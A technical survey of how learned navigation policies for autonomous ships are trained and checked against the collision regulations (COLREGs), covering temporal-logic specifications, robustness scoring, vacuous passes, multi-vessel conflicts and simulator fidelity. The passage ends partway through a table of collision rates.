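# Evaluating learned navigation policies for autonomous vessels against safety specifications

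## Learned policies, vessels and the rules they must follow

A learned navigation policy is a function, usually a neural network, that turns what a vessel observes into steering and speed commands. Developers train it on simulated or recorded voyages instead of writing its decisions by hand. A safety specification states the required behaviour precisely enough that each run of the policy either satisfies or violates it. To evaluate the policy, a tester runs it in simulation or on the water and checks each recorded run against the specification.

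For ships, much of that required behaviour comes from the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea (COLREGs). They contain 41 rules, according to *COLREG*, a summary by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. Part B covers steering and sailing. The drafters wrote the rules for human officers and left a great deal to their judgement, which is much of the reason it is hard to test a machine against the rules.

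### What the policy controls, and on what vessel

Besides a policy, an autonomous vessel needs a perception system, which combines radar, cameras, satellite positioning and AIS (the automatic identification system, by which ships broadcast position, course and speed) into an estimate of where the vessel and other ships are. It also needs a route planner to set waypoints for the voyage and a low-level controller to work the rudder and throttle. The policy usually sits between the planner and the controller, and decides whether and how to leave the route when a target ship comes close to the own ship (the vessel under test). *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026), a review, also places the choice of manoeuvre between the assessment of collision risk and the control of the vessel's motion.

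Projects divide control differently between the learned policy and conventional software. In *Sim2Sea*, Cui, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for a 17-ton uncrewed boat. The policy outputs one of 18 headings, and a conventional feedback controller sets the throttle and rudder. In the trials on the water, the speed was fixed at 10 knots, so the policy could not slow down, although this is one of the remedies the COLREGs provide. In *COLREG-Compliant Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Surface Vehicle Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Meyer, Rasheed and colleagues (2020) trained a policy that outputs the forward force and turning moment directly, with no autopilot underneath. An evaluator has to know which arrangement is under test, because the same near miss can come from a bad heading or from a controller that followed a good heading badly.

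Size matters at least as much. Large cargo ships and tankers cannot stop or turn quickly, and their propeller and rudder cannot control sideways motion independently. The boat in *Sim2Sea* has twin jets and a top speed of 32 knots. Meyer and colleagues simulated an even smaller vessel, a 1:70 model supply ship 1.255 metres long, and argued that the equations of motion keep the same form for a full-sized ship, with only the parameter values changing. That is true, but those values determine how early a turn must begin, so a good result on a small boat is weak evidence about a tanker. Underwater vehicles also move in depth, and because radio waves barely penetrate seawater, their policies cannot use AIS, radar or satellite positioning while submerged.

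### Training by reward

Reinforcement learning is trial and error, nearly always in a simulator. At each time step the policy receives an observation, which is a list of numbers describing the situation, and outputs an action. The simulator moves everything forward one step and returns a reward, a single number. One run from start to finish is an episode. Training adjusts the network so as to increase the expected return, the discounted sum of the rewards still to come:

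R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is a number a little below 1 (0.999 for Meyer and colleagues) that makes later rewards count slightly less.

Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, give a policy small enough to describe completely. It steers one vessel on a simulated open sea with one other vessel present. The observation has eleven numbers:

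- the own ship's speed and rate of turn (two numbers);
- the distance to the target ship, the target's speed, the direction in which it lies and its heading relative to the own ship's (six numbers, since each angle enters as a sine and a cosine);
- the distance and direction to the goal (three numbers).

The policy outputs an acceleration along the heading and an angular acceleration. Its observation does not include a chart, the wind or a third vessel.

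The reward is a sum of seven parts. Four apply throughout the episode: a reward for each metre gained towards the goal, and penalties for control effort, for pointing away from the goal and for leaving the normal speed range. The other three depend on events. The policy receives a reward on arrival, and penalties for breaking a COLREGs rule and for letting the circular safety zones around the two vessels touch. An episode ends on arrival or when the zones touch. The rule penalty is delayed because nobody can judge whether a vessel gave way properly until some time after the encounter began.

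All three projects use the same training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It runs the current policy for a batch of steps and estimates each action's advantage A, meaning how much better things went than the expected return from that situation. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. If ρ is the new probability of an action divided by the old one, PPO maximises the average of

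min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A)

where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. With ε at 0.2, the value in Meyer and colleagues' work, the algorithm gains nothing by making a good action more than 20% likelier in one round of updates. This keeps a lucky batch from wrecking the policy. The COLREGs enter the whole procedure only through what the designers put into the reward.

### Training from recorded traffic

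In imitation learning, the network learns to reproduce what real vessels did next in similar situations, so it needs no reward. In *JaxNaviSim*, Pham, Brahmanage and colleagues (2026) built such policies from about 141 million AIS records of more than 30,000 vessels in the Singapore Strait. An action in their simulator is a change of position and heading over ten seconds, but the records are about three minutes apart, so the demonstrations between them are interpolated along straight lines.

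A policy that learns by copying recorded voyages can pick up local habits that nobody would have thought to write into a reward. But competent crews rarely get into trouble, so the records contain few examples of recovering from it. Small errors also carry the vessel into positions that no recorded ship occupied, where the network has no examples to copy, and the errors then compound.

Pham and colleagues tested imitation policies in simulations of four anchorage areas. The better policy reached its destination in 78 to 93% of episodes and collided with another vessel in 20 to 45%. In the worst area, the median closest approach was 8.5 metres, compared with 76 metres when the simulator replayed the human tracks. Further training by reinforcement learning raised arrival rates by up to 8 percentage points but changed collision rates by no more than 1.4 points.

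The failures seem to occur because copying tracks puts too little weight on the few metres that separate a pass from a collision. The harsh test conditions are a less likely explanation. The surrounding ships replay their recorded tracks and never move out of the way, but most ships in an anchorage are at anchor and would not have moved anyway. Sluggish handling probably explains little either, because the simulator put only loose limits on how the controlled ship could move.

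### The encounter rules

This section summarises the international rules as printed in *Navigation Rules* (2026) by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The rules start from risk of collision. Under Rule 7, a vessel must assume that this risk exists if the compass bearing of an approaching vessel does not appreciably change, or if there is any doubt.

Rule 8 governs how vessels act to avoid a collision. The action should be positive and taken in ample time. A change of course or speed should be large enough for the other vessel to notice by eye or on radar, and a series of small changes should be avoided. The vessels must pass at a safe distance, and the one that acted must keep checking that its action is working until the other is past and clear. If necessary, a vessel must slow down or stop.

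Rules 13 to 17 settle who does what when the vessels can see each other.

| Rule | When it applies | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 13, overtaking | One vessel comes up on another from more than 22.5° behind the other's beam (the direction straight out to the side) | The overtaking vessel keeps clear until finally past, even if the angle between them later looks like a crossing |
| 14, head-on | Two power-driven vessels meet on opposite or nearly opposite courses | Both turn to starboard (right) and pass port side to port side |
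| 15, crossing | The courses of two power-driven vessels cross with risk of collision | The vessel that has the other on her starboard side keeps out of the way and, if circumstances allow, does not cross ahead |
| 16, give-way vessel | A vessel has to keep out of another's way | Early and substantial action to keep well clear |
| 17, stand-on vessel | The other vessel has to keep out of the way | Hold course and speed, with the exceptions described below |

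Two cargo ships, A and B, are under way at night. A is heading north and B is heading west, each at 12 knots and three nautical miles from the point where their tracks cross. If neither changes course or speed, they will collide in fifteen minutes.

From A's bridge, B lies 45° off the starboard bow and the bearing stays constant. A's officer sees B's red light, which ships carry on the port side. A has B to starboard, so A is the give-way vessel. An immediate 60° turn to starboard takes A behind B's stern with about two miles to spare. Slowing down early enough would also work. A series of five-degree corrections might avoid the collision too, but B's officer could easily miss them, which is why Rule 8 discourages them.

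B's officer sees A 45° off the port bow, also on a constant bearing, showing a green light. B must hold her course and speed. If A makes the large turn, a red light replaces the green one, and B's officer knows that A is giving way. If the light stays green, Rule 17 allows B to manoeuvre on her own once it becomes apparent that A is not taking appropriate action, though if circumstances allow she should not turn to port, towards a ship that may yet turn to starboard. The rule requires B to act once the ships are so close that A alone can no longer prevent a collision.

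B's part is harder to train because B should do nothing for most of the encounter and then act at a moment the rule does not specify. The rules also don't define "early", "substantial", "ample time" or "safe distance" numerically, so whoever writes a formal version has to supply the numbers.

Designers sometimes avoid the stand-on role. Müller and colleagues restricted their specification to the three encounters in which the own ship gives way. Meyer and colleagues had their small vessel give way to everyone because the ships it met were much larger, and they cited Rule 18, which protects vessels restricted in their ability to manoeuvre. NOAA's text defines that restriction by the vessel's work, such as dredging or laying cable, not its size. Neither project provides evidence about Rule 17.

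### Why a high reward does not show that the rules are kept

A return is a sum of rewards and penalties, so a large reward can outweigh the penalty for breaking a rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that arriving earns 100 points and breaking a rule loses 20. A policy that cuts across another ship's bow and arrives scores 80, while one that gives way and loses too much time to arrive before the episode ends scores 0. A training algorithm that works correctly will favour the first policy. A larger penalty makes breaking the rule less rewarding, but it can also produce a policy that hardly moves the ship.

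Meyer and colleagues note that trained policies tend to exploit a reward in any way possible, for instance by standing still or going in circles. A reward for staying close to the planned path would eventually teach a vessel to reach the path and stop there, so they added a term for moving along it. A stopped boat is easy to spot in a replay, but a breach of the COLREGs can look like good seamanship. Their own trained policy passed behind crossing ships in most of the simulated tests, but it crossed ahead, with a good margin, when the target came in at more than 45°. They considered this reasonable because it resolved the conflict without a sharp turn, but Rule 15 requires the give-way vessel to avoid crossing ahead if circumstances allow.

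The clearest measurement comes from Müller and colleagues, who trained one set of policies in the ordinary way, on random encounters, and others on encounters that a search program had selected because the policy broke the rules in them. All the policies had the same reward function. On 10,000 random simulated encounters, the ordinary policies earned the higher return and reached the goal in 75% of runs, against 44 to 47% for the others. But when a give-way rule applied, the ordinary policies followed it 78% of the time and the others 89 to 90%, even though the researchers had tuned the ordinary training specifically for rule compliance, over 90 trial runs. Ranking these policies by reward would have put the least compliant one first. The comparison covers two vessels on an empty sea, and the gap may well differ elsewhere, but one such reversal is enough to rule out reward as a substitute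 for checking the rules directly.

### How far learned policies are in use

As of 2026, learned navigation policies are not widely used on ships. Autonomous ships of any kind are still rare. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), which announces a voluntary safety code for autonomous cargo ships, describes the number of fully crewless or remotely operated ships as limited and the number of successful trials as growing. Among systems that choose their own manoeuvres, Cui and colleagues report that hand-designed implementations of the COLREGs have traditionally dominated. Such planners compute a manoeuvre from explicit rules and geometry, so an engineer can trace why the ship turned. In crowded water, however, rules written for two vessels can give ambiguous answers, and the planner may waver or become overcautious.

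Learned policies have mostly been tested in simulators. Early applications dealt largely with single vessels or simplified encounters (*IoT-Enabled Autonomous Maritime Navigation in Smart Ports*, 2026) and showed that a learned controller could replace a classical one. Cui and colleagues ran one of the most ambitious trials on real water, which they believe is the first success of its kind on a vessel of that size. Their boat ran in open water without a collision, but the coastlines and fixed obstacles came from the simulator's map, with real traffic added from AIS, and a qualified operator sat in the cabin ready to take over. A hand-written geometric check also ruled out headings that would soon lead to a collision, so the policy was not purely learned.

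Commercial shipping is even more cautious. Most recent ventures in AI navigation are "assisted navigation", which supports the officers on the bridge, according to The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation*. The Maritime Executive's *AI Navigation's Advocates Put a Premium on Human Skill* cites real-world test data suggesting that watchkeeping assistance lowers the risk of collision. Because those data concern officers with a better lookout, they are little evidence of how safely a policy would steer alone. Work on large ships without an officer on the bridge is at the study stage. For example, The Maritime Executive's *ABS, Polaris Shipping, HHI & AVIKUS Sign Agreement for Unmanned Bridge* announces a four-party agreement to examine the concept of a "conditional unmanned bridge".

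Product names are a poor guide to whether a system uses a learned policy. MarineLink's *Robosys Validates VOYAGER AI Maritime Autonomy Software* (2026) describes a commercial navigation system that went through 55 benchmark traffic scenarios in a Dutch research institute's simulator. "AI" in such a name can refer to a learned policy, or to learned image recognition feeding a hand-designed planner. The two fail in different ways, so an evaluator should find out which one a product uses before choosing the tests.

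## Turning the rules into formulas that a computer can check

To check a recorded run against the COLREGs, a program needs a version of the rules that leaves nothing to an officer's judgement. *Formal specification of COLREG steering and sailing rules* (Austel, Wetzig and Westphal, 2026) describes how instructions to experienced crews become technical requirements for automated systems. In 2021, Krasowski and Althoff published what they believed was the first translation of the rules into temporal logic, a family of formal languages for stating what must happen and when, in *Temporal Logic Formalization of Marine Traffic Rules*. They limited it to power-driven vessels in good visibility and deep water, away from fairways. Several later specifications are based on it, including the one Müller and colleagues used in training. These formulas don't include depth, so underwater vehicles need their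 own specifications.

### Signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, such as a distance or a heading. Its smallest unit, the predicate, has the form h > 0, where h is a number that a program computes from the vessels' positions, headings and speeds at one time step. For "the vessels are more than 1,000 metres apart", h is the distance between them in metres, minus 1,000. Longer formulas join predicates with logical connectives and with operators that refer to time.

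Every formula also has a robustness score, ρ, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it. The size of ρ is the margin by which the run satisfies or violates the formula.

| Formula | The run satisfies it when | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| h > 0 | h is positive at this step | h |
| not A | A is false | −ρ(A) |
| A and B | both are true | the smaller of ρ(A) and ρ(B) |
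| A or B | at least one is true | the larger of ρ(A) and ρ(B) |
| if A then B | A is false or B is true | the larger of −ρ(A) and ρ(B) |
| eventually[a, b] A | A is true at some step between a and b from now | the highest ρ(A) in that window |
| always[a, b] A | A is true at every step in that window | the lowest ρ(A) in that window |
| A until B | A stays true up to a step at which B is true | for each possible step, the smaller of ρ(B) there and the lowest ρ(A) before it; then the highest of these |

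Krasowski and Althoff used a related language whose formulas can only be true or false. Müller and colleagues rewrote the rules in STL and gave each predicate a score, so a search program can look for violations by trying to lower the score.

### The give-way rule

One formula covers all three encounters in which the own ship has to give way:

always ( if *persistent encounter* then eventually[60 s, 135 s] *turned* and eventually[60 s, 210 s] not *on a collision course* )

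If an encounter lasts 60 seconds, the own ship must have turned by at least 20° at some moment in the 75 seconds after that first minute. It must also be off the collision course at some moment in the 150 seconds after the first minute. In a crossing or head-on encounter the turn must be to starboard, while an overtaking vessel may turn either way.

The first condition, the persistent encounter, requires the encounter predicate to be false at one step and then true at every step for 60 seconds, so a momentary alignment of two ships does not trigger the rule. A test run that starts in the middle of an encounter never triggers it either. *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (Krasowski and Althoff, 2024) therefore assumes that no encounter rule applies at the start of a run, and testers have to build scenarios that meet this assumption.

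An encounter predicate joins three simpler ones. For a crossing encounter, they are:

- **Relative position.** The target ship lies in the own ship's starboard sector, between 5° and 112.5° from the bow. Each edge of the sector is a line through the own ship, and the score is the target's distance from the line, counted as positive on the correct side.
- **Relative heading.** The target points across the own ship's bow from right to left, with its heading 5° to 175° to the left of the own ship's.
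- **Collision course.** The ships would pass too close if neither changed course or speed.

An encounter is head-on if the target is within 5° of the own ship's bow and the target's heading is within 5° of opposite to the own ship's. The own ship is overtaking if it is faster than the target, lies in the target's stern sector, and has a heading within 67.5° of the target's.

The collision-course test uses a construction from robotics called a velocity obstacle. The program treats the own ship as a point and draws a circle of 1,800 metres around the target, combining the two ships' 900-metre safety zones. From the own ship, it draws the two lines that just touch this circle. It then subtracts the target's velocity from the own ship's. If the resulting relative velocity points between the two lines, the zones will eventually touch. To limit how far ahead the test applies, the relative speed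 must also be high enough to cover the present distance between the ships within 420 seconds.

Cargo ships A and B from the earlier crossing example show the effect of that horizon. Fifteen minutes before the collision, the bearing is already steady, but the formula does not yet classify the situation as an encounter. It does so with seven minutes left, when the ships are about two nautical miles apart. The encounter counts as persistent a minute later, and A then has 75 seconds to turn. A could complete its 20° turn with less than five minutes left and still meet the deadline, although many officers would not call that early.

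Both deadlines are also "eventually" conditions, so a single time step is enough to satisfy each. A vessel that turned, cleared the collision course for one 15-second step and swung back would pass. If it returned to a collision course, that would count as a new encounter only after another minute. This falls short of Rule 8, which requires the vessel to keep checking whether its action is working until the other vessel is clear. Krasowski and Althoff have fixed a similar loophole. Their 2021 formula required only that the crossing encounter end, which could happen because the target had moved into a different sector while the danger remained. Their 2024 version requires the collision course itself to end.

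### Working out a score

The score for the course change is the turn achieved minus the turn required, divided by the fastest rate at which the vessel can turn. In Müller and colleagues' simulations the maximum rate is 0.015 radians, or 0.86°, per second. A 12° turn to starboard falls 8° short of the required 20°:

ρ = (12° − 20°) / 0.86° per second ≈ −9.3 seconds

A 25° turn scores about +5.8 seconds, and no turn at all about −23.3.

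"Eventually" takes the highest score in its window, so a ship that turns 25° and then eases back to 15° still scores +5.8. "And" takes the lower of its two parts. If the collision-course condition scores +2 (an invented figure), the whole response scores +2 after the 25° turn and −9.3 after the 12° turn, regardless of how far apart the ships pass. The outer "always" takes the lowest score over the run, so the worst encounter sets the score for the whole run.

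Müller and colleagues convert every predicate into seconds. They divide distances by the top speed of 15 metres per second, and differences in velocity by the maximum acceleration. Without a common unit, taking the smaller of two scores would make little sense, because an angle in radians (such as 0.1) is almost always a smaller number than a distance in metres (such as 500), and the distance would rarely affect the result.

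These scores underestimate how many seconds the ship needs to turn, because the formula assumes that she is already turning at her maximum rate. In this simulator, she needs a full minute to reach that rate from a steady course, so closing the 8° gap would take about 33 seconds, not 9.3. The scores are useful for ranking runs of the same vessel, but not for measuring how much time an officer or a policy had to act.

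### Passing because nothing happened

A run satisfies "if A then B" whenever A is false, so two ships that pass ten miles apart comply with every give-way rule. This is called vacuous satisfaction. The ordinary robustness score is the larger of −ρ(A) and ρ(B), so it can be high either because the own ship gave way with plenty of room or because it never met another ship.

Interface-aware STL, an extension that Müller and colleagues adopted, computes two scores instead. The input score measures how far the run was from triggering the rule, and is positive if the trigger did not occur. For the output score, the program replaces each number in the trigger with plus or minus infinity, which preserves whether the trigger is true but not by how much. If the trigger did not occur, the output score is infinite, which means the run is vacuous. If it did, the infinity does not affect the comparison,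 so the output score equals the response's margin.

Counting vacuous runs as passes raises the compliance of Müller and colleagues' ordinarily trained policies from 78% to 96%. Krasowski and Althoff had earlier applied their true-or-false formulas to AIS tracks of about 1,300 crewed vessels in three areas off the US coast, and found that 98% obeyed all the rules. They attributed this to the space available on the open sea. But their formulas also pass any vessel to which no rule applied, so the 98% figure is a poor measure of how often crews give way when they have to.

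Vacuous runs can also include some of the best seamanship. If ship A turns 60° fifteen minutes before the collision would occur, the formula never detects an encounter, and the run counts as one in which nothing happened. A run is also vacuous if a vessel reacts in the first minute of an encounter and clears the collision course before the encounter counts as persistent. Krasowski and Althoff's 2024 version partly avoids this by predicting, from the ships' present courses and speeds, whether the encounter would last, so that a prompt turn comes after the trigger and is counted as compliant. If the formula requires the full minute, an evaluator should look at some of the vacuous runs before discarding them, because a policy that always acts early would produce mostly vacuous runs.

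### The stand-on rule

Krasowski and Althoff's formula for the stand-on vessel is short:

always ( if *stand-on* then *no turning* until not *stand-on* )

The own ship is the stand-on vessel if a target on her port side is heading across her bow on a collision course, or if another vessel is overtaking her. "No turning" means that her heading has changed by less than 10° since the duty began. The formula checks only heading, so a stand-on vessel that slowed sharply would satisfy it, even though Rule 17 also requires her to hold her speed.

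It is harder to formalize when the stand-on vessel's duty to keep its course and speed ends. Rule 17 has three stages: the vessel must hold on, then may act, then must act. Krasowski and Althoff's formula covers only the first. A separate emergency rule overrides it when a collision becomes imminent, but neither covers the middle stage, when the officer may choose whether to act.

Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems using Signal Temporal Logic*, tried to write down all three. They work at DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships. Their method takes the speeds of the two ships, assumes that they are on course to collide, and marks every position around the own ship from which the target would arrive in seven, five or two minutes. The stages then follow from where the target is:

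- outside the seven-minute line, the own ship must hold her course and speed;
- inside it, she may manoeuvre;
- inside the five-minute line, she must manoeuvre;
- the target should never come inside the two-minute line.

Time limits alone work badly when a ship approaches slowly from astern. In an example from Pedersen and colleagues, the own ship travels at 14 knots and the target at 16, so the seven-minute line is only about 430 metres behind the own ship and the two-minute line about 120 metres. They therefore add minimum distances, which depend on the size of a safety region around the target.

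The STL formula uses only two of the three lines. It limits changes of course and speed while the target is outside the seven-minute line, and it requires the target to stay outside the two-minute line. It has no term for the duty to act at five minutes. A policy that did nothing at that point would not be penalized if the target happened to turn away in time, so a lucky outcome scores as well as a correct decision. To test the decision, a tester would have to add a deadline for acting, similar to the one in the give-way rule.

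No fixed number of minutes fully captures the law here, because the moment when the give-way vessel can no longer prevent the collision alone depends on how quickly it can turn or stop. That moment comes much earlier for a loaded tanker than for a tug, and the own ship may not know which it is facing or how the tanker is loaded. Pedersen and colleagues offer their limits as examples, to be adjusted for the type of vessel, its manoeuvrability and the location.

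### Numbers that the law does not give

The difficulty with Rule 17 is a general one, because whoever writes a formula has to put numbers on terms such as "safe speed" and "readily apparent", and the choices differ widely. Krasowski and Althoff count any speed from zero to the vessel's maximum as safe on the open sea, so their simulated ship always complies. Pedersen and colleagues lower the limit in poor visibility, in dense traffic and near the shore, but the tester still has to choose how much weight to give each factor.

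Specifications from outside this line of work can use very different numbers. Costello and Xu, in *Generating certification evidence for the certification of collision avoidance*, wrote one for uncrewed US Navy vessels on ocean crossings. It is a hand-designed state machine, a fixed set of situations with rules for moving between them, and they checked it by hand against situations used to train officers. Its central threshold is the 3-2-1 rule, a rule of thumb among cautious commanding officers under which another ship is a concern if it will pass within three nautical miles ahead, two abeam or one astern.

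| | When another ship matters | Stand-on vessel may act | Stand-on vessel must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krasowski and Althoff | On a collision course, within 7 minutes | No separate stage | When the emergency rule applies |
| Müller and colleagues | On a collision course, within 7 minutes | Rule left out | Rule left out |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Criteria for geometry, relative speed and risk | 7 minutes before collision | 5 minutes before collision |
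| Costello and Xu | Closest pass would break the 3-2-1 rule | At 5 nautical miles | Once the other ship is inside the critical range |

Fifteen minutes before they would collide, ships A and B are 4.2 nautical miles apart. If A shows no sign of giving way, Costello and Xu would already allow B to manoeuvre, but under Pedersen and colleagues' limits B must keep her course and speed for another eight minutes. If B turns away ten minutes before the predicted collision, the same recorded run satisfies Costello and Xu's specification and violates Pedersen and colleagues'.

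Smaller differences matter too. The time allowed for the give-way turn is 60 seconds in Krasowski and Althoff's first paper, 70 in their second and 75 in Müller and colleagues' work. The COLREGs do not say how wide the head-on sector is, and researchers usually extend it either 5° or 10° to each side of the bow. Using 5° leaves a gap between the definitions of head-on and crossing encounters. For example, a target four kilometres away, 7° to starboard and on exactly the opposite heading, would pass at about 490 metres, well inside Müller and colleagues' safety zones. But it is too far off the bow to count as head-on, and its heading is too nearly opposite to count as crossing. Krasowski and Althoff prove that at most one of their encounter predicates can be true of two vessels at a time, but not that one always is when the vessels are on a collision course. Rule 14 deals with such cases by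 telling an officer who is in doubt to assume that the encounter is head-on, but a formula with sharp thresholds has no way to represent that doubt.

Some disagreements are about the law, and measurement cannot settle them. Krasowski and Althoff rank the stand-on rule below the give-way rules, so if the other vessel changes course and the new geometry makes the own ship the give-way vessel, the own ship must give way. Pedersen and colleagues object that this may break Rule 13, which keeps the duty to give way on the overtaking vessel even if the angle between the two vessels changes. Their objection looks right for overtaking. A ship that overtakes another on the starboard side and then cuts across its bow should not be able to make the other ship give way. Costello and Xu avoid the problem by fixing each vessel's role when the two come within sight of each other and keeping it until the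 encounter ends.

The thresholds also have to be compatible with each other. Krasowski and Althoff point out that if a formula detects an encounter too late, the emergency rule can apply halfway through a correct give-way manoeuvre, and no policy could then satisfy the specification. They tuned the thresholds by hand to prevent this and left a proof that the rules can always be satisfied to future work.

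Pedersen and colleagues plan to study AIS records and accidents and to interview experienced navigators, which may yield better thresholds. Meanwhile, a tester can score the same recorded runs under several sets of thresholds without repeating the simulations. A violation that appears under every reasonable set points to a problem with the policy, while one that appears under only a single set may be due to the specification.

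### When several vessels meet

*Staying on Spec* (2026), which deals with monitoring a vessel when its sensor data are uncertain, points out that the COLREGs always define an encounter between two vessels. When a third vessel is present, the duties can contradict each other. Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*, give the example of a ship that one vessel is overtaking while another crosses from starboard. The ship must hold its course for the overtaking vessel and turn to starboard for the crossing one. Rule 2 puts avoiding a collision above strict compliance, but the COLREGs do not specify which of the two duties the ship should break.

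Pedersen and colleagues scored a similar case in simulation, without a learned policy. The own ship meets one vessel head-on, which calls for a starboard turn, and must stand on for another that crosses from port. Both other vessels sail straight ahead, so only the own ship manoeuvres. When it turns to starboard at once, it scores +0.86 on the head-on rule and −1.0 on the stand-on rule, on a scale from −1 to 1. In a second run, it sails a full circle before turning to starboard, and every score is positive, including +1.0 on the stand-on rule.

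That last score is a concern for anyone who plans to use such formulas without human review. A ship sailing in a circle is not holding its course, and the officer on the crossing vessel could not tell what it was going to do. The formula may have failed to detect this because it measures the total change of course, which is zero after a full circle. Or the crossing ship may already have been inside the seven-minute line, where manoeuvring is allowed. A policy trained on this score could learn to sail in circles.

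Most researchers avoid the conflict by testing with only two vessels. Krasowski and Althoff do so because they see no clear legal specification for encounters with more, and think regulators will have to provide one. Müller and colleagues add that with several adversarial vessels, it is easy to construct an encounter in which the own ship must break some rule. A search for violations would find many of these encounters, which wouldn't help evaluate the policy. The restriction is sensible for research, but it leaves out crowded waters, where vessels most need testing.

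Lercher and colleagues propose judging such encounters by giving the vessel a separate score for each rule and each other vessel. They cap every score at zero, so complying by a wide margin earns no credit and cannot offset a violation elsewhere. A regulator then ranks the concerns behind the rules, for example with collision avoidance at the top, and may leave some unranked. One manoeuvre is at least as good as another if, wherever it scores worse, it scores better on something that ranks higher. A vessel behaves legally if, given what the others do, it has no strictly better manoeuvre available.

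This lets an evaluator separate violations the vessel could have avoided from those the situation forced on it. Lercher and colleagues applied the method to seven encounters with two to four vessels. They used a planner, not a learned policy, to compute manoeuvres from the ranking. They could trace every violation in its chosen solutions either to a conflict with a higher-priority or unranked rule or to a requirement that no available manoeuvre could meet. An evaluator could in principle apply the same test to a learned policy's recorded run, if they can work out what else the vessel could have done.

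The result still depends on the ranking. Suppose a regulator leaves the stand-on and give-way duties unranked. Under the earlier thresholds, the stand-on duty allows a heading change of up to 10°, and the give-way duty requires 20°. Every turn between 10° and 20° is then an acceptable compromise, because moving towards either end improves one score and worsens the other. A 12° turn therefore counts as legal, even though it breaks both duties and is the kind of small, ambiguous alteration that Rule 8 warns against. To exclude it, the regulator would have to rank one duty above the other or separately require any turn to be large enough for other ships to notice.

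## Choosing the simulator and the test encounters

An evaluator can check a formula only against recorded runs, and nearly all recorded runs of learned policies come from simulators. The evaluator must therefore decide how the simulated world behaves and which encounters to test. Either decision can change the collision rate more than switching policies would.

### What the simulator has to represent

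The model of ship motion matters most, because it determines which evasive maneuvers are possible. Pham and colleagues compared four such models in JaxNaviSim, the benchmark they released in November 2026. In the basic model, each action changes the ship's position and heading over a ten-second step, and the only limits are a speed of 40 knots and a turn of 45° per step. This allows turns five times as fast as in Müller and colleagues' simulator, even though JaxNaviSim's ships are large cargo vessels and tankers.

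This model also lets a ship travel sideways or backwards. A policy trained purely by reinforcement learning did both in one of the traffic lanes of the Singapore Strait. The largest gap in each run between its heading and its direction of travel averaged about 170°, which means the ship was moving stern first. It also accelerated hard enough to go from rest to ten knots in under four seconds. Its collision rate was the second lowest of the four policies tested there, but a real ship could not have achieved that rate by moving this way.

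A stricter model of ship motion can be less accurate. Large ships cannot move sideways on command, so Pham and colleagues also built a model in which the ship moves only where its bow points. But real hulls slip sideways in a turn. When the researchers ran the human crews' tracks through this model, small errors accumulated, and the ships collided in 20% of episodes in one anchorage and 44% in another. The same tracks produced no collisions in the basic model. Any evaluator can easily repeat this check. If recorded voyages end in collisions when replayed, the simulator needs fixing before it is used to test a policy.

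Another model adds a steering lag, so a helm order takes several steps to change the rate of turn. In two anchorages, arrival and collision rates stayed within four percentage points of the basic model's. In the strait's eastern traffic lanes, the collision rate hardly changed, but the arrival rate fell from 95% to 88%. Nobody fitted the lag to a real ship, so these figures don't show how much handling would matter for a particular vessel.

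Many simulators leave out wind, waves and current, which can be a serious omission. Larsen, Heiberg and colleagues (2021) assumed a calm sea in *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning*, with the same 1:70 model ship that Meyer and colleagues used. When Pham and colleagues added a sea current to the basic model, an imitation policy trained without one reached its destination in 66% of episodes in one anchorage, down from 89%, and its collision rate rose from 20% to 31%. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the data on the current have a grid spacing of about nine kilometres, and because the recorded tracks already reflect the real current, so the simulated current is added on top of it.

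Perfect sensors are another common assumption. Larsen and colleagues give their policy the exact velocity of the nearest moving vessel in each direction, and leave estimating it from sensor data to future research. Pham and colleagues added a hand-written safety layer to their imitation policy, which forecasts where nearby ships will be over the next 160 seconds, assuming constant velocity, and replaces the policy's action if the hulls would overlap. The layer reduced collisions in the four anchorages from 20–45% of episodes to 1–3%, but the whole improvement disappeared with random position errors of 10 metres or more.

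This is probably because the layer estimates each ship's velocity from two positions ten seconds apart. Errors of 10 metres in both can make an anchored ship appear to move at almost three knots, which puts its forecast position off by more than 200 metres after 160 seconds. Real position errors tend to persist from one reading to the next, so they would harm the layer's performance less than the errors in this test. But an evaluator who simulates only perfect sensors would miss the weakness.

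The simulator also needs a rule for what counts as a collision. JaxNaviSim uses each ship's length and beam to check whether the hulls overlap, but only every ten seconds. Two ships meeting head-on, each at 12 knots, close by more than 120 metres between checks, so the simulator can miss a brief contact.

### Ships that replay and ships that react

The simplest way to get realistic traffic is to replay AIS tracks and let the policy take the place of one of the ships. The other ships then repeat their recorded movements regardless of what the policy does. If the policy slows down, a ship astern may run into it, although any real crew would have gone around. Other ships may also turn to avoid the replaced ship's recorded position when the policy has steered somewhere else.

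The effect of replay depends on which ship the policy controls. Suppose that in the recording of the earlier crossing example, cargo ship A turned to starboard and passed behind cargo ship B. If the policy controls A, replay is a fair test of whether it gives way. If it fails to, the replay is harsher than reality, because B sails on into a collision that a real officer would have been required to try to prevent. If the policy controls B, A gives way every time, even if B behaves erratically. The test never includes a give-way vessel that fails to act, which is the situation that makes Rule 17 difficult. A good score as the stand-on vessel in replayed traffic is therefore weak evidence that the policy can follow that rule.

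Pham and colleagues also tested policies by having copies of the same policy steer every qualifying ship, so the ships could react to each other. They ran these tests in two traffic lanes and at two intersections where ships join, leave or cross the lanes.

| Area | Imitation policy: replayed traffic | Imitation policy: reacting traffic | Pure reinforcement learning: replayed traffic | Pure reinforcement learning: reacting traffic |
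|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection 1 | 7% | 13% | 14% | 65% |
| Intersection 2 | 5% | 10% | 28% | 57% |
| Eastern lanes | 10% | 14% | 9% | 68% |
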